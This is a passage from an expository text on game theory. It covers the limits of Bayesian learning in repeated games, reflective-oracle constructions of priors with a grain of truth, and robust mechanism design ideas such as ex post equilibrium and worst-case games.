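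Suppose player 2 is nearly certain that player 1 will never defect first, and so cooperates in period 4. Player 1 then defects without provocation and cooperates in the next period. No strategy on the list does this, so player 2 gave this history probability zero and has no posterior. Player 2 could add player 1's plan to the list, but reverse Bayesianism does not determine its weight, and best replies to the longer list may be missing from it too. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian player usually has to be more sophisticated than the opponents it considers possible.

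### Nachbar's three conditions

A broader prior doesn't solve the problem, because no prior lets a player learn every strategy. Whatever a player's forecasts are, some strategy always chooses the action that the player considers less likely. Against that strategy, the forecasts are wrong by at least 1/2 in every period. A player can therefore learn to predict only some of the possible opponents, and these have to include the ones who play best replies.

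Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that their opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized this to a conflict between three conditions on the sets of strategies that the players consider possible:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to predict the other's actions.
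- Diversity, which Nachbar abbreviates as CSP: if a set contains a strategy, the sets also contain simple variants of it, such as the same rule with the actions relabelled. For every strategy that randomizes, they contain one that does not and that always picks an action to which the original gives at least some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player has a best reply, or nearly a best reply, in the set that the opponent considers possible.

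Suppose two players repeat matching pennies, in which player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. Each is certain that the other plays heads (H) with some fixed but unknown probability. These beliefs satisfy the first two conditions if the possibilities include always playing H and always playing tails (T). But a player who has seen 60 Hs and 40 Ts expects about 60% Hs and plays the best reply to that without randomizing. The best reply changes as the counts change, and neither player's actions resemble tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. Nachbar compares this to players who are each certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

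The general proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any strategy of player 1 that does not randomize, the twin is a strategy for player 2 that applies the same rule to the history but plays the opposite side, so player 1 loses in every period. By diversity, player 1 considers the twin possible, and by learnability, player 1 would eventually predict these losses if they occurred. Player 1 could then do better by tossing a coin, which yields 0 on average instead of −1. So the original strategy is not a best reply in at least one situation that player 1 considers possible. The argument also rules out the randomizing strategies in the set, because if one were nearly optimal, the non-randomizing strategy that diversity pairs with it would be too, and that strategy has an evil twin.

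This proof works for all discount factors if the payoff each player can guarantee without randomizing is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can force on them. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. If the players are impatient enough, the impossibility extends to every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant in a single period. The diversity condition is also easy to satisfy, because any limit on complexity meets it, whether the limit allows a memory of one period or anything that a computer program can do.

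Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that learnability is too strong a requirement, because players don't need to learn strategies that no sensible opponent would use. If the players want to choose different sides, an evil twin that always copies player 1 hurts itself as much as player 1. Norman therefore requires only that players can predict the course of play when both choose approximately best replies. In games where the players want to choose the same action, this is possible even with a uniform prior over all strategies that remember a limited number of periods, if the players know the limit and it is high enough. In matching pennies, the twin benefits from its strategy, and Norman's weaker condition still leads to a contradiction when players are impatient enough.

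### Tastes drawn from a continuum

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether players could do better with less diverse beliefs or a non-Bayesian method of learning. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, allow any beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions, but add uncertainty about payoffs. Two people play matching pennies once a day for small prizes, such as a coke or a bag of chips. Their tastes never change, but neither knows the other's, and the value each player places on each prize was drawn at random from a continuum.

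Consider players who care only about the current day. If A is sure to play H, and B predicts this, B is sure to play T. But then A, predicting that, would not have played H. The same problem arises with any other pair of definite actions, so both can forecast well only if they randomize. A rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent. Suppose losing costs B 1, a coke is worth 1 to B and a bag of chips 1.1. B wins the coke by playing T against H, and the chips by playing H against T. If A plays H with probability $p$, B is indifferent when

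$$-p + 1.1(1-p) = p - (1-p),$$

so B's forecast has to be exactly 2.1/4.1, or about 0.512. But B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the history. There are finitely many histories of each length, so B can make only countably many different forecasts in the whole game. If B's value for the chips comes from a continuum, the required forecast is almost surely not among them. With probability one, then, neither player ever randomizes, and at least one of them forecasts badly every day.

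Patient players are harder to analyse because they may respond to past play in predictable ways, without randomizing. Foster and Young show that in matching pennies, players who both forecast well must still randomize many times in a row, which is possible only for a set of payoffs with probability zero. The theorem covers all two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria use every action, if the random part of the payoffs is small enough. In these games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Such a failure has positive probability in any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed errors.

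It does not help the players to know the distribution from which nature drew the tastes, as they would in a Bayesian game with a common prior. They can then make forecasts that are correct on average over all the types that fit the history but wrong for almost every particular opponent. An outside observer may still see H and T come up about as often as in equilibrium, so a model with a continuum of types can describe overall frequencies well even though its players cannot predict each other.

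### A posterior that settles on the wrong opponent

Learning can fail even when the opponent doesn't react to the player. Suppose that in each period the opponent names a number drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which the player is trying to learn. If only finitely many numbers are possible, the player will learn the distribution as long as the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of it. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that when any whole number is possible, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong distribution even if the prior meets this condition.

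A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the opponent names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The player's prior includes a wrong distribution $r$, which gives 1 a probability of 1/4 and makes each further number three quarters as likely as the one before. It also includes approximations $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ to the truth, where $p_m$ is correct for all numbers below $m$ and puts the remaining probability on $m$ itself. These get arbitrarily close to the truth as $m$ grows. For example, $p_{11}$ is wrong only about numbers from 11 upwards, whose total probability is 1/1024.

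But the player has to discard $p_m$ as soon as the opponent names a number above $m$. After 1,000 periods the largest number is usually about 10, so only approximations from about $p_{10}$ onwards remain. No observation ever rules out $r$, but $r$ fits the data less and less well, and after 1,000 periods its likelihood is typically about $10^{-125}$ times that of the truth. This would normally make its posterior probability negligible. But suppose the prior weight of $p_m$ is proportional to $10^{-4^m}$, which for $p_{10}$ is below $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The remaining approximations then start with so little weight that $r$ still has more posterior probability than they do, and the gap keeps growing. The player becomes certain that the opponent names 1 with probability 1/4, even though the opponent has named it in half of all periods.

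This could not happen if the prior had a grain of truth, because the bound on total forecast errors would then apply. The prior in the example gives positive weight to opponents close to the true one, but none to the true one itself.

Freedman contrasts such cases with a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Loosely, if any method can find the truth from the data, Bayesian learning also finds it, except for a set of possible truths to which the player's own prior gives probability zero. This is reassuring if a lottery with known probabilities selected the opponent, but if the player chose the prior only for convenience, the truth may be one of the exceptions.

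Some priors, called "tail-free", avoid the problem. One can build such a prior by choosing at random how much probability goes to the number 1, then independently what share of the remainder goes to 2, and so on. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, report that tail-free priors always lead to the truth, but that mixing one with a single favoured distribution may destroy this property. A player who adds a hunch about the opponent to a tail-free prior may therefore fail to learn how the opponent plays.

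### An oracle for programs that predict each other

Leike and colleagues looked for a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extended and corrected their solution. Both papers treat strategies as computer programs that can toss coins. A program could try to predict its opponent by simulating the opponent's program, but if the two simulate each other, neither ever finishes.

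A reflective oracle avoids this regress. It is an imaginary device for questions of the form "does program $T$, given input $x$, return 1 with probability greater than $p$?" It outputs yes if the probability is greater than $p$, no if it is less, and may answer at random if the two are equal. The program $T$ can itself consult the oracle, so some questions are about the oracle's own answers.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Randomizing resolves the paradox in the same way that tossing coins lets players reach an equilibrium in matching pennies. If a program may run forever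 without producing an output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, so every program defines a complete strategy.

A player can now predict an opponent without simulating anyone. The player asks whether the probability of some action is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range of possible values each time. The oracle also helps to choose between actions. Suppose two actions have expected payoffs $v_a$ and $v_b$ between 0 and 1. The player considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

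$$\tfrac12\,(1 + v_a - v_b)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, the player chooses action $a$, and otherwise $b$. When the payoffs are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the player then randomizes.

The set consists of every strategy that such programs can compute with one particular reflective oracle. It includes tit-for-tat, all the strategies $g_t$ and every other strategy that an ordinary program can compute. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each strategy in the set a positive weight. A program with access to the oracle can compute both the forecasts from a suitable prior of this kind and a best reply to them. The best reply is therefore in the set, and the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

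### Known and unknown games

If the players know the game and repeat it forever, this set meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with such priors eventually play almost as in an epsilon-equilibrium, for every positive epsilon, if the payoffs are computable. In matching pennies, very impatient players eventually choose each side about half the time. The 2016 article suggested such a result, but Wyeth and colleagues say the article did not state or prove it correctly.

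The other main result is about players who don't know the game, and may not even know that it has other players. The game can be any computable game, repeated or not. Here a grain of truth is not enough for Bayesian players, because a player who thinks an action too likely to cause a permanent loss will never try it, and so will never discover if it is safe. Both articles therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis about the environment at random, according to its posterior probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. Players then experiment enough that, for every positive epsilon, the probability that a player's strategy is within epsilon of a best reply converges to one. But unlike Harsanyi's players, they do not maximize expected payoff given their beliefs.

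Neither result contradicts the impossibility theorems, because the set fails the part of Nachbar's diversity condition about strategies that do not randomize. It satisfies the rest of that condition, along with learnability and consistency. The set contains a strategy that, in period $t$, queries the oracle for the action of the $t$th program on the list and takes the opposite action. Every non-randomizing strategy in the set is on the list, so in the period matching its position it takes an action that this strategy never would.

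Foster and Young's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that payoffs are drawn from a continuum, and there are only countably many computable games. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equally good, because the way it completes unfinished programs affects the players' forecasts. If payoffs vary continuously, the theorem still applies to almost every pair of players.

### Running the oracle

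No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the correct one. Someone who stops the program early can't tell how far off its latest answer is. With a program that calculates pi, by contrast, one can tell which digits are already certain.

The program searches for tables of approximate answers. At stage $k$, a table covers the first $k$ questions on a list, with each answer a probability in steps of $2^{-k}$. The program runs the machines in those questions for $k$ steps and rejects any table that contradicts the results. At stage 10, each of the ten questions has 1,025 possible answers, so there are more than $10^{30}$ possible tables. The construction proves that a large set with a grain of truth exists, but it does not provide a practical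 way to play.

Wyeth and colleagues find it harder to defend the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they can differ in how they resolve ties and complete unfinished programs. A strategy that relies on one oracle may be impossible to compute with another, so a player with a different oracle could give it probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share an oracle. For two strangers, the assumption requires a good deal of agreement before the first move, which the broad prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

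## Methods that do not need a list or a prior

Players who learn by Bayes's rule need a prior that already covers the opponent they face. In some games, such as certain auctions, a player can find the best action without any beliefs about the opponents. Economists can also look for rules and predictions that hold across many type spaces. Most of these methods still need a list of the payoffs an opponent might have.

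### Bidding without beliefs

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows their own value $v$ for the object can do no better than bid $v$, whatever the rivals' types are, because their bid affects only whether they win. If they win, they always pay the highest rival bid.

- If $m < v$, winning yields $v - m$, which is positive. A bid of $v$ wins, and no other bid yields more.
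- If $m > v$, winning yields a loss. A bid of $v$ loses the auction and yields 0, and no other bid yields more.
- If $m = v$, winning and losing both yield 0.

Bidding $v$ is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a best reply to anything the others might do. The bidder doesn't calculate an expected payoff, so it doesn't matter whether the rivals have finitely many types, whether their strategies are measurable, or whether anyone has thought of their types.

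In a first-price auction, the best bid depends on the distribution of the rival's value. When two bidders' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each bids half their value. Suppose instead that the rival's value is below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so that high values are more likely. The earlier calculation, with $x^2$ in place of $x$, gives

$$\frac{d}{dv}\big(v^2\beta(v)\big) = 2v^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta(v) = \tfrac23 v.$$

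A bidder with a value of 0.8 should now bid 0.53 instead of 0.40. If they wrongly assume a uniform distribution and bid 0.40 against a rival who bids two thirds of their own value, they win with probability 0.36 and earn 0.144 on average. The correct bid earns 0.171, so the mistake costs about a sixth of the profit.

A bidder in a second-price auction still has to know their own value. The builder who was unaware of the buried pipes bid honestly and won a job that would have lost money.

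The bids also have to be secret. Suppose the rival sees the other bid first, then bids 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A bidder with a value of 0.8 would lose by bidding honestly, so they should bid 0.5 and get the object for nothing. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) shows that a designer can achieve an efficient outcome even when participants have mistaken beliefs, but only if the mechanism is leakage-proof. To maximize revenue when information leaks, the designer needs to know the details of those mistaken beliefs.

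Few games give every player a dominant strategy. The entrant in the entry game has none, since entering is better against a soft incumbent and staying out is better against a tough one. Even someone who can choose the rules may be unable to give every player a dominant strategy. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a group votes on three or more options, each of which can win, and its members may rank them in any order, honest voting is dominant for everyone only when one member dictates the result.

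### Ex post equilibrium

A weaker requirement is that players should not regret their actions after learning everyone's private information. Let $\theta_i$ be player $i$'s payoff type, which is the part of their private information that affects payoffs, without their beliefs, and let $\theta$ list all the payoff types. Strategies form an ex post equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every $\theta$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

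$$u_i\big(\theta, \sigma_i(\theta_i), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\theta, a_i, \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})\big).$$

This condition contains no probabilities, unlike the one for Bayesian equilibrium.

Suppose two companies bid for an oil field in a second-price auction, and each has surveyed a different part of it. If their survey results are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the field is worth $s_1 + s_2/2$ to company 1 and $s_2 + s_1/2$ to company 2. Neither knows its own value, so neither can simply bid it. But it is an ex post equilibrium for each company to bid 1.5 times its own result. If company 1 wins, it gains

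$$s_1 + \tfrac12 s_2 - \tfrac32 s_2 = s_1 - s_2,$$

which is positive exactly when $s_1$ is the larger number. A bid of $1.5\,s_1$ wins in just those cases, so company 1 would not want to change it after seeing the other survey.

This strategy is not dominant. Suppose the results are 0.6 and 0.4, so the field is worth 0.8 to company 1. Company 2 should bid 0.6, but it also wants to keep company 1 out of the region, a motive that is not in the model, so it bids 0.85. Company 1 bids 0.9, wins, and pays 0.85 for a field worth 0.8. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020) explains that a dominant strategy has to be a best reply to all behaviour, while an ex post equilibrium strategy has to be a best reply only to behaviour that the equilibrium prescribes for some combination of the others' types.

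### Rules that work on every type space

Exchanges use much the same trading rules every day without asking traders what they believe about one another. In *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987), Robert Wilson described a research programme to find out whether familiar rules, such as those of double auctions, perform well across a wide range of economic environments. He argued that game theory would come close to reality only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions about common knowledge.

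Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, took up this challenge using Harsanyi's own method. Assuming less common knowledge means allowing more types, so they asked what a planner can achieve on every type space that players with given payoff types might have. Suppose the planner wants the outcome $f(\theta)$ when the payoff types are $\theta$. Honesty is ex post incentive compatible if, for every player, every $\theta$ and every false report $\theta_i'$,

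$$u_i\big(\theta, f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\theta, f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})\big).$$

If this condition holds, honesty is a best reply under any belief, because it is a best reply in each case that the belief averages over. For the converse, suppose some mechanism has a Bayesian equilibrium with the outcome $f(\theta)$ on every type space. One of these spaces has a type of player $i$ who is certain of the others' types. This player can obtain $f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})$ by acting as a type with payoff type $\theta_i'$ would. In equilibrium the player cannot gain from doing so, which is the ex post condition.

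Implementation on all type spaces therefore reduces to ex post implementation when the planner wants a single outcome for each combination of payoff types. Bergemann and Morris prove that the same holds when several outcomes are acceptable, if payoffs are linear in money and the planner can use any payments. The equivalence can fail if payments must balance. A planner with several acceptable outcomes may then be able to choose among them according to the players' beliefs.

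With this result, a planner facing two players with two payoff types each has to check only eight inequalities, even though the universal type space over those payoff types is uncountable. But "all type spaces" means all beliefs about a fixed set of payoff types, so none of these spaces includes a player with a payoff type outside that set.

A planner who can rule out some beliefs may need less than ex post incentive compatibility. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) requires honesty to be optimal for every belief in a given set. Suppose a player who lies gains 1 against a rival of type H and loses 2 against a rival of type L. If the player gives H probability $p$, lying is unprofitable when $p - 2(1-p) \le 0$, or $p \le 2/3$. A planner who knows that $p$ never exceeds 2/3 can therefore rely on honesty, although the mechanism is not ex post incentive compatible. If the set contains all beliefs,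 it includes certainty about each rival type, so the requirement becomes the ex post one.

Even ex post incentive compatibility does not guarantee that players will reach the intended equilibrium. In a second-price auction for an object worth between 0 and 1 to each of two bidders, one could always bid 1 and the other always 0. Neither can gain by deviating, but the object may go to the bidder who values it less. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, distinguishes partial implementation, where some equilibrium has an acceptable outcome, from full implementation, which excludes unacceptable outcomes in every equilibrium. Full implementation on all type spaces needs further conditions, roughly that a player's value does not depend too strongly on what the others know. Chung and Ely (2019) point out that auctions with interdependent values, like the one for the oil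 field, can also have inefficient equilibria, and look for conditions that make the efficient equilibrium more secure.

### When information has several dimensions

Each survey result in the oil example is a single number. Ex post implementation becomes much harder when a player knows two separate numbers. Suppose player 1 knows how much they like a painting, $p$, and its resale value, $r$. The painting is worth $p + r$ to player 1 and $0.4 + r$ to player 2, and a planner wants to give it to whoever values it more.

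| | Personal taste $p$ | Resale value $r$ | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Player 1 |
| Case B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Player 2 |

Player 1 has the same preferences in both cases and will make whichever report is more profitable. Player 1 will be honest in both only if winning costs exactly 0.8 more than losing. But with that price difference, if the resale value in case B rose to 0.65, the painting would be worth 0.85 to player 1. Player 1 would then claim to be in case A and win the painting, although player 2 should still get it.

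Goals other than efficiency fail too. *The Limits of ex Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) studies settings with multidimensional signals, interdependent values and payments. It proves that, generically, the only deterministic rules a planner can implement ex post are constant, meaning that the outcome is the same whatever the players report. "Generically" means that exceptions require special payoff functions. The painting example is one exception, because a planner could still offer the painting to player 1 at a fixed price and give it to player 2 if player 1 refuses.

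In their proof, Jehiel and colleagues compare how different players trade off one piece of information against another. For player 1, an extra 0.1 of personal taste makes up for 0.1 less resale value, while player 2 does not care about player 1's taste. They show that under any nonconstant deterministic rule, some of these rates of substitution would have to be the same for all players. This requirement is a system of differential equations that generic payoff functions do not satisfy.

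Together with Bergemann and Morris's equivalence, the theorem implies that in such settings a planner who wants a deterministic rule to work on every type space has to choose one that ignores what the players know. A weaker requirement is that players' actions be optimal given what the mechanism reveals, even if they might regret those actions after learning everything. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (2007), by the same economists, gives an example in which this requirement allows a rule that is not constant.

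### Guarding against the worst case

In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed games in which players have no probabilities for the unknown payoffs. The players know only that the state of nature lies in some bounded set $U$, and each of them maximizes the lowest expected payoff that any state in $U$ could produce. In a robust-optimization equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy satisfies

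$$\sigma_i \in \arg\max_{\sigma_i'} \; \min_{\theta \in U} \; u_i(\theta, \sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}).$$

The set $U$ can be a continuum because players don't have to average over it. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) reports that an equilibrium exists under standard regularity conditions. With finitely many actions, the expected payoff in each state is linear in a player's own probabilities. The lowest of these payoffs is therefore concave, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

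Suppose two firms choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and each unit earns a margin of $a - q_1 - q_2$. They know only that $a$ is between 9 and 15. The worst case is always $a = 9$, so each firm maximizes $q_i(9 - q_1 - q_2)$, and in equilibrium both produce 3. Each then earns at least 3 × (9 − 6) = 9.

If $a$ is actually 12, each earns 18. A firm that knew this could produce 4.5 against the other's 3 and earn 20.25, so its caution costs 2.25. The quantities are therefore an epsilon-equilibrium of the game with $a = 12$, with epsilon 2.25. Radi (2017), in *Robust games*, uses this connection to explain why rational players might settle for an epsilon-equilibrium. Caution can also benefit both firms. If both had known that $a$ was 12, they would have produced 4 each and earned only 16.

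One drawback is that somebody has to choose $U$. If $a$ turns out to be 5, the firms lose 1 on every unit. They could include 5 in the set, or even 0 to be safer, but then any production might lose money, so neither firm would produce anything. The worst-case rule also ignores information about which cases are likely. An entrant using it in the entry game would stay out after a low signal because the incumbent might be tough, forgoing an expected payoff of 1.4.

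The worst-case rule can also leave too many options open. Suppose a seller can make a good of quality $q$ at a cost of $q^2/2$, and a buyer values each unit of quality at either 1 or 2. The seller can guarantee a profit of at most 0.5, by offering quality 1 at a price of 1. Adding a second offer, quality 2 at a price of 3, raises the profit from the high-value buyer from 0.5 to 1 but leaves the guarantee unchanged, so the two menus tie under the worst-case rule. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that robustness alone often does little to narrow the choice, and breaks such ties with a ranked list of beliefs. The first belief covers only the worst cases, and later ones matter only when the earlier ones leave a tie. In the example, the longer menu is better under a second belief that includes the high-value buyer.

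Experience can limit what players need to guard against. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) concerns members of a large population who interact repeatedly and allow that their models may be wrong. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players' conjectures must fit the feedback they receive but may be false about anything it does not reveal. An opponent with unusual payoffs then causes no trouble as long as their behaviour stays the same. The method describes settled play, so it cannot help a player who meets such an opponent for the first time.

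### Predictions for every information structure

An outside observer may know the possible payoffs but not what the players have learned about them. In 2016, Bergemann and Morris proposed a way to describe everything that could happen in such a case. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be a common prior over states of nature, and imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player, choosing the actions $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid \theta)$. The rule $\mu$ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

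$$\sum_{\theta,\,a_{-i}} \psi(\theta)\,\mu(a_i, a_{-i} \mid \theta)\,\big[u_i(\theta, a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(\theta, a_i', a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

This mediator asks for no reports, unlike the mediator in a communication equilibrium. The rules that satisfy the condition describe exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayesian equilibrium under some information structure with this prior.

In the entry game, suppose an observer knows that the incumbent is equally likely to be tough or soft, but has no idea how accurate the entrant's market report is. Let $e_T$ and $e_S$ be the probabilities of entry against a tough and a soft incumbent. When the entrant stays out, entering must not have been better on average:

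$$2(1 - e_S) - (1 - e_T) \le 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_S \ge \tfrac12(1 + e_T).$$

The condition for entering, $2e_S - e_T \ge 0$, then holds automatically. The probability of entry, $(e_T + e_S)/2$, is lowest when $e_T = 0$ and $e_S = 1/2$, which gives 1/4. A report that identifies half of the soft incumbents and lumps the rest with the tough ones achieves this minimum. A useless report leads to entry every time, so the method shows only that the probability of entry is between 1/4 and 1, whatever the report contains.

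With finitely many states and actions, a Bayes correlated equilibrium always exists, because players who learn nothing about the state play a finite game, which has an equilibrium. The observer no longer has to specify a type space, but a game with no equilibrium on a particular type space still has none. The observer also needs a prior over states, whereas interim correlated rationalizability starts from each type's own beliefs.

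*Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) considers a case between fixing one type space and allowing all of them. The analyst knows the players' belief hierarchies approximately, but does not know whether the players also share signals that reveal nothing about payoffs, like the number in the coordination game. The analyst accepts an outcome as a prediction only if every game close to the model has an outcome approximately consistent with that prediction. The true game may still not be close to the model.

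### An opponent with payoffs outside the model

The methods differ in what happens when an opponent's payoffs are not among those the modeller considered:

| Method | What it takes as given | With an opponent outside the modelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | The rules and the player's own payoffs | The strategy is still a best reply |
| Ex post equilibrium | All possible payoff types, and what each does | The strategy may no longer be a best reply |
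| Robust game | A set of possible payoffs, and the others' equilibrium strategies | The guaranteed payoff may fail |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | The states, the payoffs in each, and a prior over them | The bounds on behaviour may fail |

Company 2's wish to keep its competitor out of the region was enough to break the ex post equilibrium. In the robust game, a rival firm that cares only about market share might produce 7 units instead of 3. If $a$ is 9, the cautious firm then loses 3 instead of earning at least 9. The bound on entry fails if one incumbent in ten would buy the entrant's only supplier, which would cost the entrant 30. If the entrant knows this, the other incumbents are still equally likely to be tough or soft, and there is no market report, entering yields 0.45 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.55 on average, so the entrant never enters.

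Only a dominant strategy remains optimal whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and even it does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values an object at 0.8 and bids that amount, while a rival values it at 0.5 but also enjoys making the winner pay. If the rival bids 0.79, the honest bidder gains 0.01 instead of the 0.3 it would have gained had the rival bid 0.5, although no other bid would have done better. If the rival misjudges and bids 0.85, the rival wins despite valuing the object less. A planner who chooses a second-price auction for its efficiency therefore still has to assume that the bidders' payoffs are of the expected kind.

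When no dominant strategy exists, a player can choose a strategy by the payoff it guarantees whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, tossing a fair coin guarantees an average payoff of 0. But it also averages only 0 against an opponent who always plays heads, and the player could have won every round against that opponent.

Even these protections depend on a complete list of actions. If nobody allowed for bribery when setting the rules, a second-price auction does not protect an honest bidder from a rival who bribes the auctioneer to reveal the bids. A mechanism that pools awareness would not help if only the rival had thought of the bribe, because the rival has no reason to mention it.
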